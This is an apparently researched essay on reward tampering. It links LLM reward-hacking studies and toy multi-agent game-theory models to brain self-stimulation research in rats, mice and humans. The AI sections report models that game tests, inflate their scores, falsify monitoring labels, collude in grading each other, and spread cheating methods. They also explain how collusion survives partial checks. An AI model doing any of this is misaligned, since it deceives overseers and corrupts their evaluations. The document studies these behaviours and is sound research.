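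Çağatan and Zhao then trained four smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four of the games. These did not include the tomato game, so the runs show how reward hacking develops, but not channel tampering. The algorithm compared several attempts at the same game and reinforced the better ones. Before training, the models scored near the bottom on both measures. After training, the 14-billion-parameter model had an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25 in the supervisor game. In the boat race, it settled on the single-arrow trick, with an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0.

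The researchers attribute both failures to a lack of exploration. The models understood the games well enough to find a trick that earned reward at once, and then never tried anything better. To encourage exploration, the researchers added an entropy bonus, as in PPO. With a weight of 0.01 the models learned the same exploits, and with 0.1 they wrote nonsense. Prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer record of past moves and more precise credit for individual steps didn't solve the problem either.

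The explanation fits the boat race better than the supervisor game. Completing laps can bring an observed reward of about 50, which is more than the single-arrow trick brings, so the trick is a mistake even by the model's own reward, much like the behavior of the agents in DoorKey. A learner that happened to complete a lap could discover this. In the supervisor game, the shortcut brings the highest observed reward when nobody is watching, so a better learner that explored more would still take it.

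### Feedback that reinforces a bias

Many language models learn from human preferences. People compare pairs of the model's answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model trains on those predictions. Hahm and colleagues call it "alignment tampering" when the model's answers distort this feedback so that training strengthens an unwanted bias.

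Suppose a model's good answers tend to mention "AI" and its poor answers don't. People prefer the good answers, but their choices don't record the reason, so the reward model learns to favor the word as well. To test this, researchers gave a model such a habit and ranked its answers with GPT-4.1. In 41% of pairs, only the preferred answer contained the word, compared with 0.12% where only the rejected answer did. Human raters produced a similar imbalance. Further training on this feedback raised the share of answers that mentioned "AI" from 19% to 100%.

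This differs from ordinary reward tampering because the judge didn't favor the bias itself. When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word 79% of the time. The bias spread only because the word tended to appear in better answers, and it didn't spread when biased and unbiased answers were equally good. It also spread when the researchers picked the best of several answers using outside reward models that didn't favor the word. In that case, nothing had corrupted the reward model, and the problem came entirely from the mix of answers available to it.

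The effect doesn't require the model to know that it is in training, although the name suggests a plan. The researchers built the link between bias and quality themselves, and they leave open whether ordinary training produces it. Repeated fresh feedback had slowed the growth of the bias by the fifth round, but answer quality then improved more slowly too.

### What developers and evaluators report in 2026

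Several reports from 2026 examine commercial models during training or in tests. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, graders reward one coding style, while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The difference between the copies' behavior shows whether the model follows the graders' preference or the other authority's.

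Later versions followed the grader more than earlier ones did, while their preferences among the other authorities changed little. In a test of honesty, a model could finish its task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor, and whether a late version broke it depended strongly on what the documents said graders reward. These results agree with the earlier finding that a late version of o3 followed hints about reward over instructions. The models had no access to their scores, so the tests measure a tendency to please a grader rather than a tendency to interfere with one.

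Højmark and colleagues also cite two system cards, the reports that developers publish on a model's abilities and risks. According to the card for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. The card for Claude Fable 5 reports that the model increasingly kept track of whether its environment could be exploited for reward, and that this sometimes affected its behavior. Because these observations come from training, any successful exploit could have changed the model's weights. But the 5% figure measures awareness of a grader, which a model can have while working honestly, so it is not a rate of tampering.

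*Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, describes two new ways the model inflated its scores on AI research tasks. Anthropic also lists case studies from July 2026 in which models from several developers misbehaved, including by falsifying the labels used to monitor AI systems. Such behavior makes test results less trustworthy even though it doesn't change the models' weights.

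*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) separates two behaviors that can both be reported as cheating on programming tests. A model may change the tests, or it may copy the correct solution after finding it in the files it has been given. Only changing the tests is tampering, so protecting the tests would not stop the copying.

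## Several agents with shared or separate reward channels

The language models in these experiments mostly tampered alone, as the robot did in its flat. But developers also run many agents at once, sometimes as copies of the same network. One agent's tampering can then change the rewards the others receive, what they learn, and whether their own levers keep working.

Toy models of wireheading, such as the gridworld by Aslanides, usually contain one agent. Searches of the preprint server arXiv found no minimal model with several wireheading agents, though one may exist elsewhere. The robot calculations below apply standard game theory and probability to the flat and are unpublished. The experiments are published, but most study related problems.

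### One counter for three robots

Suppose three robots share one counter. It gives each of them a reward of 0.6 while all three clean, and the maximum of 1 when at least one presses the lever. For each robot, the advantage of pressing over cleaning is 0.4 times the probability that neither of the others presses. If one robot always presses, the others therefore gain nothing by pressing too.

The owner may therefore find one robot at the lever and two still cleaning out of habit. The two cleaners would get the same reward for sitting still, and if cleaning carried even a tiny penalty, they would do better to stop. An owner who inspected one robot at random would find it cleaning two times out of three.

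### Separate levers that need a working machine

Now each robot has its own counter and lever, but all the counters run on one computer in the cellar. In any step when no robot cleans, the computer clogs with dust and gives no reward. A robot that cleans gets a reward of 0.6, and a robot that presses its lever gets 1 if another robot is cleaning and 0 otherwise. The single robot in the earlier model had to protect its lever itself, but here each robot would prefer another to do it. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma.

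Suppose each robot independently presses with the same probability p. A robot will mix the two actions only if they bring the same expected reward. The other two both press with probability p², so this requires

1 − p² = 0.6,

which gives p = √0.4, or about 0.63. All three press at once with probability p³, so the computer goes untended about 25% of the time.

Each robot's expected reward is 0.6, the same as it would earn without levers. The owner loses out, because on average only 1.1 robots clean instead of three. With n robots, the condition becomes 1 − pⁿ⁻¹ = 0.6, so adding robots makes neglect more likely.

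| Number of robots | Steps on which each robot presses | Steps on which nobody cleans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 40% | 16% |
| 3 | 63% | 25% |
| 10 | 90% | 36% |
| 100 | 99% | 40% |

The robots can do better by taking different roles. If one cleans and two press, none of them gains by switching, and the computer never stops. The average reward across the robots is then 0.87, and if they take turns, each robot averages that amount. Separate learners tend to drift towards fixed roles. When one robot happens to press a little more than the others, pressing becomes less rewarding for them, so they clean more. Their cleaning then makes pressing even more rewarding for the first robot.

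Copies with a single shared policy can't separate like this if they all see the same thing. Their behaviour then depends on how the designer credits reward. If each copy's own reward reinforces its own action, they settle at the 63% worked out above. If the total reward reinforces every copy's action, they maximize (1 − p) × 0.6 + p(1 − p²), which peaks at p = 0.37. Sharing the reward this way keeps the levers working more often, because the computer goes untended on only 5% of steps, and it raises the average reward to 0.70.

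How often the robots press the lever also depends on the stakes. If one untended step destroyed the computer and ended all reward for good, each robot with γ = 0.99 would press on only about 8% of steps, and the computer would last about 1,850 steps on average. On the other steps, the robots would do work that looks honest, but they would do it to avoid losing the lever.

The benchmark in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) offers a loose comparison for the role of shared weights. Its gridworlds test whether agents balance several needs, use resources sustainably and share. In one, two agents need the same food tile, only one can eat at a time, and each earns a cooperation score when the other eats. None of the environments has a tamper action.

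In five of the six comparisons of network type and layout, PPO agents scored about −90 whether or not they shared weights, slightly worse than agents acting at random. In the sixth, where the layout stayed fixed, agents with separate weights scored −3.6 and agents with shared weights scored −43.9. Shared weights may have made it harder to take turns, but a difference in one of six comparisons is weak evidence. A set of handwritten rules scored 48.5 on the fixed layout, so even the pair with separate weights was far from solving the task.

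### Agents that grade each other

A designer can prevent the simplest form of reward tampering by having someone other than the agent set its reward. If two robots set each other's rewards, neither can raise its own directly, but each can raise its partner's.

Suppose an honest grade for cleaning is 0.6 and an inflated one is 1, so inflating a grade gives the partner an extra b = 0.4. The owner checks one grade in ten and deducts 1 from the grader's reward if the grade is inflated, so inflating lowers the grader's reward by c = 0.1 on average. In a single round, neither robot inflates, because doing so raises only its partner's reward.

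Over many rounds, they can trade. Each robot inflates as long as its partner has always done so, and otherwise grades honestly forever. A robot that stops inflating saves c in every round from now on, but loses b in every round after this one. It keeps to the arrangement if

γb/(1 − γ) ≥ c/(1 − γ),

which simplifies to γ ≥ c/b. In the example, any discount factor of at least 0.25 is enough. The arrangement is possible but not inevitable, since a robot with an honest partner gains nothing by being the only one to inflate.

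The owner can stop the inflation by checking more grades, which raises c. At γ = 0.9, the robots stop inflating once the owner checks more than 36% of grades. Replacing partners also helps, but only if it happens often. If a robot gets a new partner with probability s after each round, and new partners start out willing to inflate, the robots can sustain inflation only if γ(1 − s) ≥ c/b. With the original 10% checks, s would have to exceed 72% to stop them. The threat also fails if a robot can't tell how its partner graded it, or if both know which round is the last. Neither inflates in the last round because no later round remains in which to retaliate. That removes the threat from the round before, and so on back to the start.

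Rewarding each robot with the sum of both grades, minus any fines, would be a mistake. Inflating a grade would then add 0.4 to the shared total for a loss of 0.1, so both robots would do it from the first round without any threat. Shared reward improved maintenance in the cellar, but it makes this kind of tampering easier.

The nearest published experiments use language models that check each other's work. *PROVE* (2026) describes two agents that work together for ten episodes. Each may accept the other's work only after reading its complete log, but the log is too long to send, so the rule requires them to reject everything. An agent that does so learns that its verdict was wrong, because its partner's work was correct. Feedback like this would push an agent to accept work it hasn't read, even if the two agents had made no deal.

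*Sticky Collusion* (2026) studies two agents that earn reward for accepting each other's work, and reports that their collusion persists after the reward stops and after a new partner replaces one of them. The threat calculation doesn't predict this, because the agents have no reward left to lose once it stops. A habit carried over from earlier episodes would explain it better.

### Agents that pay each other reward

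Some designers deliberately let agents change each other's reward. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) examines gifts that lower the giver's reward by exactly as much as they raise the receiver's. It proves that such gifts add no new pure equilibria (stable outcomes in which no agent randomizes) to a one-shot game. They can add equilibria to a repeated game, because one agent's behaviour may depend on receiving a gift. The threat in mutual grading works the same way. But these gifts have c = b, so two agents that only swap gifts gain nothing. Inflating grades is attractive because giving a high grade can lower the giver's reward by much less than it raises the receiver's.

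Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried both costly and free gifts. Ten agents gathered apples worth 1 each, which grew back only if other apples remained nearby, so a greedy group could strip the orchard for good. An agent could also fire a beam that removed others for 25 steps, or send a gift worth 1, divided among the agents within range. The experiment compared three rules:

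- The giver loses as much reward as it gives.
- Each agent has 40 units per episode to give away, which it can't keep for itself.
- Each agent gains one unit to give away for every two apples it gathers.

The last two rules add new reward to the system. Lupu and Precup warn that if the budget is large and agents give often enough, gifts could draw the whole group away from gathering apples. The agents would then raise each other's reward, much like the two graders.

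Under all three rules, the agents eventually stopped giving gifts, since each did better by accepting gifts and spending its own time collecting apples. Lupu and Precup say reciprocity requires many chances to repay and a way to recognize cheats. Their agents couldn't tell each other apart, so no agent could withhold gifts from one that never gave any.

Gifts helped the group only when the giver lost reward by giving. Agents that could give without losing reward, like agents that couldn't give at all, went through a long collapse from about episode 1,500 to 3,500, in which they stripped the orchard. Agents that lost reward by giving avoided this collapse, partly because of what they learned early in training. They often gave gifts at random then, and learned to fire their beam at any agent in range to avoid losing reward. By the time apples grew scarce, they already knew how to use the beam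 to reduce competition. Lupu and Precup think the gifts also encouraged some restraint. The ability to give reward can therefore change what agents learn even if they hardly use it in the end.

Ordinary learners struggle to influence other agents by giving them reward, because the reward changes the receiver's behaviour only after many updates. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduces an agent that predicts how the reward it gives will change what others learn. Each agent uses a function to set how much reward it gives the others. It is penalised for giving reward and can't use the function to reward itself, which rules out the simplest way for an agent to tamper with its own reward.

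In one game, an agent earns a reward of 10 for leaving through a door, but another agent must first pull a lever and take a penalty of 1. The lever is part of the task, and pulling it doesn't tamper with anyone's reward counter. Ordinary learners never cooperated. Agents that could give each other reward came close to the best possible total, which is 9 with two players and 8 with three. In a second game, one agent learned to clean a polluted river, while the other gathered the apples that grew as a result and rewarded the cleaner.

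The rewards that one agent gave its partner could favor the wrong behavior, as other reward functions can. Late in training on the river game, the agent also rewarded its partner for firing the cleaning beam and missing the waste. Yang and colleagues suggest it had forgotten the difference between hits and misses because its regular partner no longer missed. A partner that kept learning could exploit this by firing the beam without cleaning up any waste.

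An agent that can give rewards to others can also use them to benefit itself while leaving the group worse off. Yang and colleagues paired such an agent with an ordinary learner in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and it got its partner to cooperate while it defected. Their joint reward was about −3, compared with −2 when both cooperated. Yang and colleagues leave open how to prevent this kind of exploitation, and suggest that research on reward tampering could help.

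### Copies that share weights

Copies of an agent can also affect each other by pooling what they learn. Suppose every robot has a lever in its own flat and a 0.1% chance of discovering it at each step. One robot finds its lever within 100 steps with probability

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.5%.

With 100 robots, the chance that at least one finds a lever is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. The first discovery comes after about 10 steps on average.

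If 100 robots learn separately, about 90 of them still haven't pressed their levers after 100 steps. If they share weights, each press changes all of them. The Q-learner described earlier took about 9,000 steps to make the nine accidental presses that led it to prefer the lever. A hundred copies that update the same estimates make nine presses in about 90 steps. At one step per second, the owner has a minute and a half to react instead of two and a half hours. After that, all the copies prefer the lever, including those that have never pressed one.

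The result depends on how the designer combines the updates. Suppose a policy-gradient method averages the experience of all 100 copies into a single update of the usual size. The copies then learn no faster on average, because one robot's press counts for only a hundredth of the update. But they are much less likely to all miss the lever by chance. Over 1,000 steps, a single robot has a 37% chance of never pressing it, while the chance that none of the 100 robots presses it is practically zero.

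These figures assume that the copies explore independently. A hundred copies that make the same random choices in identical flats discover no more than a single copy would. If only one flat has a lever, the chance of finding it within 100 steps is still 9.5%, however many copies are running elsewhere. One advantage of sharing weights is that the owner can correct all the copies with a single update.

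### Copies that share only a written record

Agents with fixed weights can still pass on a trick by leaving it where others will read it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 language-model agents. The agents wrote code for problems with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. They could report the fault or submit honest code, but the instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test. The tests stayed unchanged, so breaking this rule was reward hacking, not tampering.

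Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced this increase to one sentence telling the teams that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

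An accepted cheat gives other agents permission and a working method. To separate the two, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. They copied it more often when it was labeled "accepted", so permission matters. But most still copied it when it was labeled "rejected", which suggests that the method matters too. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, and 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

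Vaid also connected 256 agents in networks where each saw the work of six neighbours, without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheats among the others rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

Unlike a change to shared weights, this influence can end once agents no longer have the record. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on another problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they provide more evidence about how cheating spreads than about how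 often it starts.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, studied a form of reward hacking that does count as tampering. They trained small open models to write programs that could make the test software report a pass for code that didn't work. They then showed several of these programs to agents without this training that were working on other tasks. With programs from the more influential of two source models, Claude Opus 4.7 used the trick in 52% of its submissions after seeing three examples and 85% after seeing ten. GPT-5.5 stayed below 1%, as did most of the open models. Hu and colleagues note that models with low rates may have been unable to carry out the trick rather than unwilling.

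Tampering could continue after the agent that started it was gone. Hu and colleagues built chains in which each agent saw only programs from the agent before it that had passed the tests. When tasks were easy enough, honest solutions gradually made up a larger share of the programs. On hard tasks, tampering persisted in several chains, and in one it became more common as the code gained more persuasive justifications. This fits the earlier finding that tampering is most attractive where honest work earns little reward. When an agent reviewed the code, fewer tampered programs got through, but separate reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

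*PROVE* also cites an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR found that OpenAI agents involved in a coordinated intrusion in July 2026 had taken a strong interest in their scorer.

### Selection from outside

Learning strengthens whatever behavior raises a robot's counter, but the owner may choose which robots to copy by another standard. Suppose the owner chooses by looking at the floors, and robots that press the lever (wireheaders) leave 0.9 times as many copies as the others. The ratio of wireheaders to other robots is then multiplied by 0.9 each generation, so it falls to about a tenth of its starting value after 22 generations (0.9²² ≈ 0.1).

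Selection may not remove wireheading completely, because new robots can discover the lever. If 1% of the copies of non-wireheaders become wireheaders in each generation, and all copies of wireheaders stay wireheaders, the wireheaders' share of the population settles at 10%. In general, the share settles at the discovery rate divided by the 0.1 disadvantage. If the discovery rate is 10% or more, the share approaches 100%, even though wireheaders leave fewer copies.

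If the owner instead reads the counters and copies robots in proportion to their observed reward, selection favours wireheaders. A wireheader scores 1 and an honest robot 0.6, so the ratio of wireheaders to honest robots grows by two-thirds per generation and rises tenfold within five generations. Hu and colleagues observed a small version of this problem. Agents that assigned work to others could come to favour those that tampered, even though the assigning agents didn't tamper themselves.

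Selection can also shape the reward function. Reinforcement learning doesn't specify where reward comes from, so Singh, Lewis and Barto put it in an evolutionary context in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* In a later paper with Jonathan Sorg, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, they develop a framework where a good reward function is one that leads to evolutionary success across environments. An animal learns from its reward, but selection depends on whether it survives and reproduces. A lever that raises reward is therefore dangerous to the animal when pressing it makes survival or reproduction less likely.

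Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether simulated organisms could learn with natural selection as their only feedback. Populations that combined learning with evolution were more likely to survive to the end of the simulation than populations with only one of the two. Combining both in the robots could remove reward functions that lead learners to a harmful lever, if enough robots encounter such a lever.

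Rare levers exert little selection pressure on the reward function. Suppose one kind of robot would press any lever it found and another kind never would, but only 1% of robots ever encounter a lever. If pressing still reduces a robot's copies by a tenth, the vulnerable kind leaves only 0.1% fewer copies on average. Its ratio to the other kind then takes about 2,300 generations to fall tenfold, compared with 22 if every robot encountered a lever. If no robot ever encounters a lever, selection favors neither kind.

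## What happened when animals and people could stimulate their own reward circuits

Natural selection can't have shaped how rats respond to a lever that stimulates their own brains, because wild rats never encounter one. The psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner gave laboratory rats such a lever at McGill University in the early 1950s, after an accidental discovery with a badly aimed electrode. Olds was sending a brief current into a rat's brain whenever it entered one corner of a box, and the rat kept going back there. In a 1956 article reproduced on HedWeb's *James Olds*, he writes that he first thought the rat was curious, but changed his mind when he found he could lead it almost anywhere by giving it a small shock for each step in the right direction.

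Nobody definitively verified where the tip of that electrode lay, according to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*. X-rays suggested the tip was in or near the septal area, just above the hypothalamus.

### Response rates and electrode sites

Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, tested rats in a box with a large lever. For the first three hours, each press sent current to the rat's brain, and then the lever did nothing for half an hour (NeuWrite West, *Olds & Milner, 1954*). The score was the share of 30-second intervals in which the rat pressed at least once. With electrodes in the septal area, rats pressed far more when the current was on. At many other sites the current made no difference, and at some the rats avoided it. This score can't distinguish a mild reward from a strong one, because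 a rat that presses once per interval scores as high as one that presses thirty times.

Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, counted how often rats pressed a pedal that could deliver current to their brains. The pedal lay in front of the only opening in the box, so even without current rats stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour, and about five times an hour or less after that. With a rewarding electrode, they pressed it 200 or more times in the first hour. At the best electrode sites, rats learned within a minute or two and then pressed once or twice a second.

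| Electrode site | Presses per hour |
| --- | --- |
| Tegmentum, in the midbrain | Up to 7,000 |
| Back of the hypothalamus | Often about 5,000 |
| Front of the hypothalamus | 400 to 1,100 |
| Preoptic area, further forward | About 3,000 |
| Front of the forebrain | About 200 |

Olds attributes these differences to the number of reward cells around the electrode tip. A stronger current reaches cells farther away, and at many sites it made the animals press faster. In one part of the septal area, the rate of pressing reached its full level at 10 microamperes and stayed there up to 150, as if a thin band of reward cells lay among neutral ones.

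Electrodes often landed on rewarding sites. In a roughly random sample of 76 electrodes, rats worked for the current at 36 and avoided it at 11. In a later account, Caltech's *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*, Olds gives lower shares, with a quarter to a third of sites rewarding and about one in twelve aversive.

Olds's colleagues suspected that the current merely excited the rats, which then stepped on the pedal by accident because it was large and the box was small. Others suggested that each shock left something like an itch, which the next shock relieved. Olds therefore made hungry rats run a maze to reach the pedal. The first run of each day came long after any itch should have faded, but the rats' time on that run still fell from over 100 seconds on the first day to 12 seconds on the fourth.

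The pedal's value to a rat changed with the state of the rat's body, whereas the robot's lever had a fixed value. With electrodes at some brain sites, rats pressed more when they were hungry. At another site, a castrated rat pressed for a current of 15 microamperes while it had enough testosterone, but wouldn't press even for 55 when its testosterone was low.

Rats also did not always raise the current as high as they could. Purdue Fort Wayne's *Stein & Ray (1959) Figure 1* shows records from two rats that each had two levers. Either lever delivered the same burst of pulses, but one made the next burst slightly stronger and the other slightly weaker. By switching between them, both rats kept the current within a narrow range for hours. The records are evidence against treating a rat as a maximizer of current, though the sample is small and a strong current may also have reached cells whose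 stimulation is aversive.

### Did rats starve at the lever?

The experiments suggest that whether rats pressed the lever until they starved depended on how long they had access to food. Popular accounts often leave out this condition.

One early test used a T-shaped platform with food at the end of both arms. A rat that had gone 24 hours without food received brain stimulation halfway down the right arm, and it stopped there every time instead of going on to the food. Olds also put an electrified grid between two pedals. Well-fed rats endured more painful shocks to reach the next pedal than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would endure to reach a meal. In 1958 he judged that the drive for stimulation was at least twice as strong as hunger in some cases, but he later reported that the rats took four times as much shock.

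How much rats pressed in long sessions depended on where the electrode was. In sessions of 24 or 48 hours, rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus pressed for as long as they physically could. One pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. But a rat with a septal electrode might press 1,000 times in a one-hour session and only about 1,000 times in a whole day, so the reward at that site appeared to satiate.

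An experiment that Olds describes in the Caltech article comes closest to the starvation story. Rats had 45 minutes a day to eat, just enough to stay healthy. When a second pedal in the same box delivered stimulation, they gave up food almost completely, and Olds says they would have died if the experimenter hadn't intervened.

In *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, Rossi and Stutz (1978) made thirsty rats choose between water and brain stimulation. The rats went without water for 23½ hours and then had half an hour with two levers, one for each. After four days of this and a recovery period, the researchers repeated the test with food. Of 16 rats, 8 almost totally neglected both food and water, and the other 8 kept drinking and eating at a steady rate. Another six rats were left out of the test because they hardly pressed for stimulation at all.

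The rats that deprived themselves and the rats that kept eating differed in where their electrodes were. Seven of the rats that deprived themselves had the electrode tip in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres that runs through the hypothalamus, and one had it in the ventral tegmental area, where many dopamine neurons lie. None of the rats that kept eating had a tip in the bundle. The rats that deprived themselves had also pressed faster for stimulation before the test. This doesn't prove that some rats were more vulnerable than others, since the stimulation itself may have been more rewarding for the faster pressers.

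Rossi and Stutz also checked whether the current made the rats feel full. They recorded the stimulation each rat gave itself during the test, then later delivered the same pattern while only the food or water lever worked. The rats ate and drank normally, so they had neglected food because pressing for stimulation competed with eating, not because the current removed their hunger.

In these experiments, the lever and the only meal of the day were available in the same half-hour, so each minute at the lever was a minute not spent eating. A rat with both available all day could alternate between them. Valenstein and Beer (1964), in *Continuous opportunity for reinforcing brain stimulation*, gave one rat unlimited access to stimulation for 20 days. It averaged 29.2 presses a minute, or about 840,000 in total, and was still pressing when the researchers ended the test. A rat can't live that long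 without water, so it must have left the lever often enough to drink.

When Olds cut the current to the first rat in the lever box, the rat pressed the lever about seven more times and went to sleep.

### Heath's patients

The psychiatrist Robert Heath began implanting electrodes in patients at Tulane University in the 1950s, at first to treat schizophrenia. *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders* reports that patients felt pleasure when he stimulated the septal area, but that the treatment worked poorly and early patients had many complications, including infections and seizures. Olds was more positive, writing that reports from patients with electrodes were often confused but repeatedly favourable, and that stimulation kept patients in better condition than drugs did.

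Some patients could operate the current themselves. José Delgado, a physiologist who also worked with implanted electrodes, describes a man with narcolepsy, which causes sudden sleep, in *Physical Control of the Mind*. The man wore a stimulator with several buttons, which counted his presses over seventeen weeks. He most often pressed a button that stimulated the septal region of his brain. It made him feel "good", as if he were approaching an orgasm, but he never reached one and often felt impatient and anxious. The button also greatly relieved his narcolepsy, so he had a medical reason to press it.

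In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), Heath concluded from two patients that people may stimulate a site at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. One patient often pressed a button that seemed to almost bring back a memory. He found this frustrating and kept pressing to try to bring the memory into focus.

The best-known patient is a 24-year-old man whom Heath called B-19. Moan and Heath (1972) report in *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* that septal stimulation brought him pleasure, euphoria, relaxation, confidence and sexual motivation. According to the figure usually quoted from Heath's work, B-19 pressed the button up to 1,500 times in a three-hour session. He protested when the researchers then disconnected him.

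The experiment aimed to change B-19's sexual behaviour. He had a history of epilepsy, depression and drug abuse, and Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* notes that he was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part. That makes it doubtful that he consented freely. The evidence is also weakened because he had reason to tell the researchers what they hoped to hear, and they had reason to see success.

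Another Tulane experiment, from 1963, raises a different ethical problem. A 35-year-old man with electrodes in eight brain structures had a lever and a button, and the researchers kept changing which electrode each one activated. Like B-19, he operated the controls himself, but other people decided what they did. *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"* treats this experiment as a clear case of mind control.

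### A patient who tampered with her stimulator

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes an electrode implanted for a less contentious purpose, to relieve a 48-year-old woman's chronic pain. Its tip was in a part of the thalamus that relays touch and other bodily sensations, which is not one of the classic reward sites. She found that the current also caused erotic sensations, though never an orgasm.

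At the worst stage, she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed an ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial, and she repeatedly tampered with the device to get a stronger current. At times she begged her relatives to limit her access to it, then demanded it back soon afterwards. She kept using the device despite episodes of rapid heartbeat.

This is the closest human parallel to the robot at its lever, including the effort to turn the reward up. But it is a single case, and reports of compulsive use are rare among the many pain patients with similar implanted stimulators. Her requests to have the stimulator taken away are also hard to explain with the toy model, in which a robot that has learned to press the lever has no other values left to act on.

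### Wanting and liking

The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson argue that "liking", the pleasure of getting something, and "wanting", the pull that makes an animal pursue it, are two different processes. They usually occur together but rely on partly different brain systems. After the discovery of self-stimulation, it was natural to assume that an animal works hardest for what feels best. Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, still credits Olds and Milner with bringing pleasure into the brain.

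Rats can't report pleasure, so researchers film their faces for signs of it. Rats lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one, much as human babies do. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998), Berridge and Robinson studied rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain. These rats would starve next to food unless someone fed them, yet they licked their lips normally when sugar reached their tongues, so they still liked sugar even though they no longer worked to get it.

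In a 1991 experiment by Berridge and Elliot Valenstein, stimulating the hypothalamus made rats eat eagerly but didn't make them lick more in response to sweet tastes. If anything, they showed more signs of dislike. Stimulating a site like this can therefore increase wanting without increasing liking.

The human cases are less clear. B-19 reported euphoria, which suggests that he both liked and wanted the stimulation, if his reports are reliable. The man with narcolepsy felt some pleasure, but also an urge that was never satisfied. Heath's patient with the elusive memory is the strongest case of wanting without liking, because he kept pressing a button that frustrated him. Berridge has questioned whether even B-19's electrode caused much pleasure, since a strong urge to press again could produce the same behavior.

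Standard reinforcement learning has no separate term for liking. The robot's counter changes what the robot does next, so observed reward models reinforcement and wanting better than it models pleasure. The number of times a wireheaded animal presses is not enough evidence to claim that it is in bliss.

### Mice with the same lever

An electrode excites every kind of cell near its tip, and its exact position varies from animal to animal, so it is hard to tell whether the animals themselves differ. *The Role of Dopamine in the Context of Aversive Stimuli* notes that most sites that support vigorous self-stimulation lie along the paths of dopamine neurons. A more precise test would therefore activate only those neurons.

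In optogenetics, researchers use a virus to put a light-sensitive protein into one type of neuron, then activate those neurons with light from a thin optical fibre. In *Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction*, Pascoli, Terrier and colleagues (2015) let mice press a lever to activate dopamine neurons in their own ventral tegmental area. The mice quickly learned to do this. The researchers then paired some of the light with a mild foot shock. Some mice kept pressing and others largely stopped.

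In a second paper, *Stochastic synaptic plasticity underlying compulsion in a model of addiction* (2018), Pascoli and colleagues report a similar split. Roughly 60% of the mice kept pressing for the light despite the shocks, and roughly 40% gave up. The mice came from an inbred line, so they were nearly identical genetically. They had the same training, and the light targeted the same type of neuron in the same region. Both groups had pressed readily before the shocks began.

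Differences in genes or in access to the lever are therefore poor explanations for the split. The mice may still have differed slightly in how many neurons took up the protein, where the fibre ended, and what they had experienced earlier in life. The 60% figure also comes from only one strength of shock. A harsher shock would presumably stop more mice, just as the rats on Olds's grid stopped once the pain was bad enough.

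Pascoli and colleagues call the mice that persevered compulsive. In the robot model's terms, however, a mouse that accepts a shock may be getting enough reward to outweigh it. Mice given nearly the same lever and the same penalty responded differently, but their behaviour alone can't show that those that persevered were acting against their own interests.

### Drugs as partial access to the channel

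A drug resembles a reward lever because it acts on the brain's reward circuits without the food, company or success that normally activates them. Cocaine, for example, blocks the removal of dopamine after neurons release it, and nicotine excites dopamine neurons.

Drug use only partly resembles self-stimulation. A rat can stimulate itself twice a second, while a drug takes seconds to hours to act and then has to wear off. Drugs reach the whole body, so a large dose may cause sickness or death before it brings more reward. They also produce tolerance, which weakens later doses, and some cause withdrawal, which gives a user a reason to continue even if the drug no longer brings pleasure. The user has to find and pay for each dose. People also take drugs for reasons that have little to do with direct reward, such as pain relief or fitting in with friends.

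*Probability and predictors of transition from first use to dependence on nicotine, alcohol, cannabis, and cocaine* (Lopez-Quintero, Pérez de los Cobos and colleagues, 2011) used a survey of about 43,000 American adults to estimate how many users ever become dependent. A companion paper from the same year estimated how many dependent people eventually stop meeting the criteria, which researchers call remission. An older survey by Anthony, Warner and Kessler (1994) provides a comparison.

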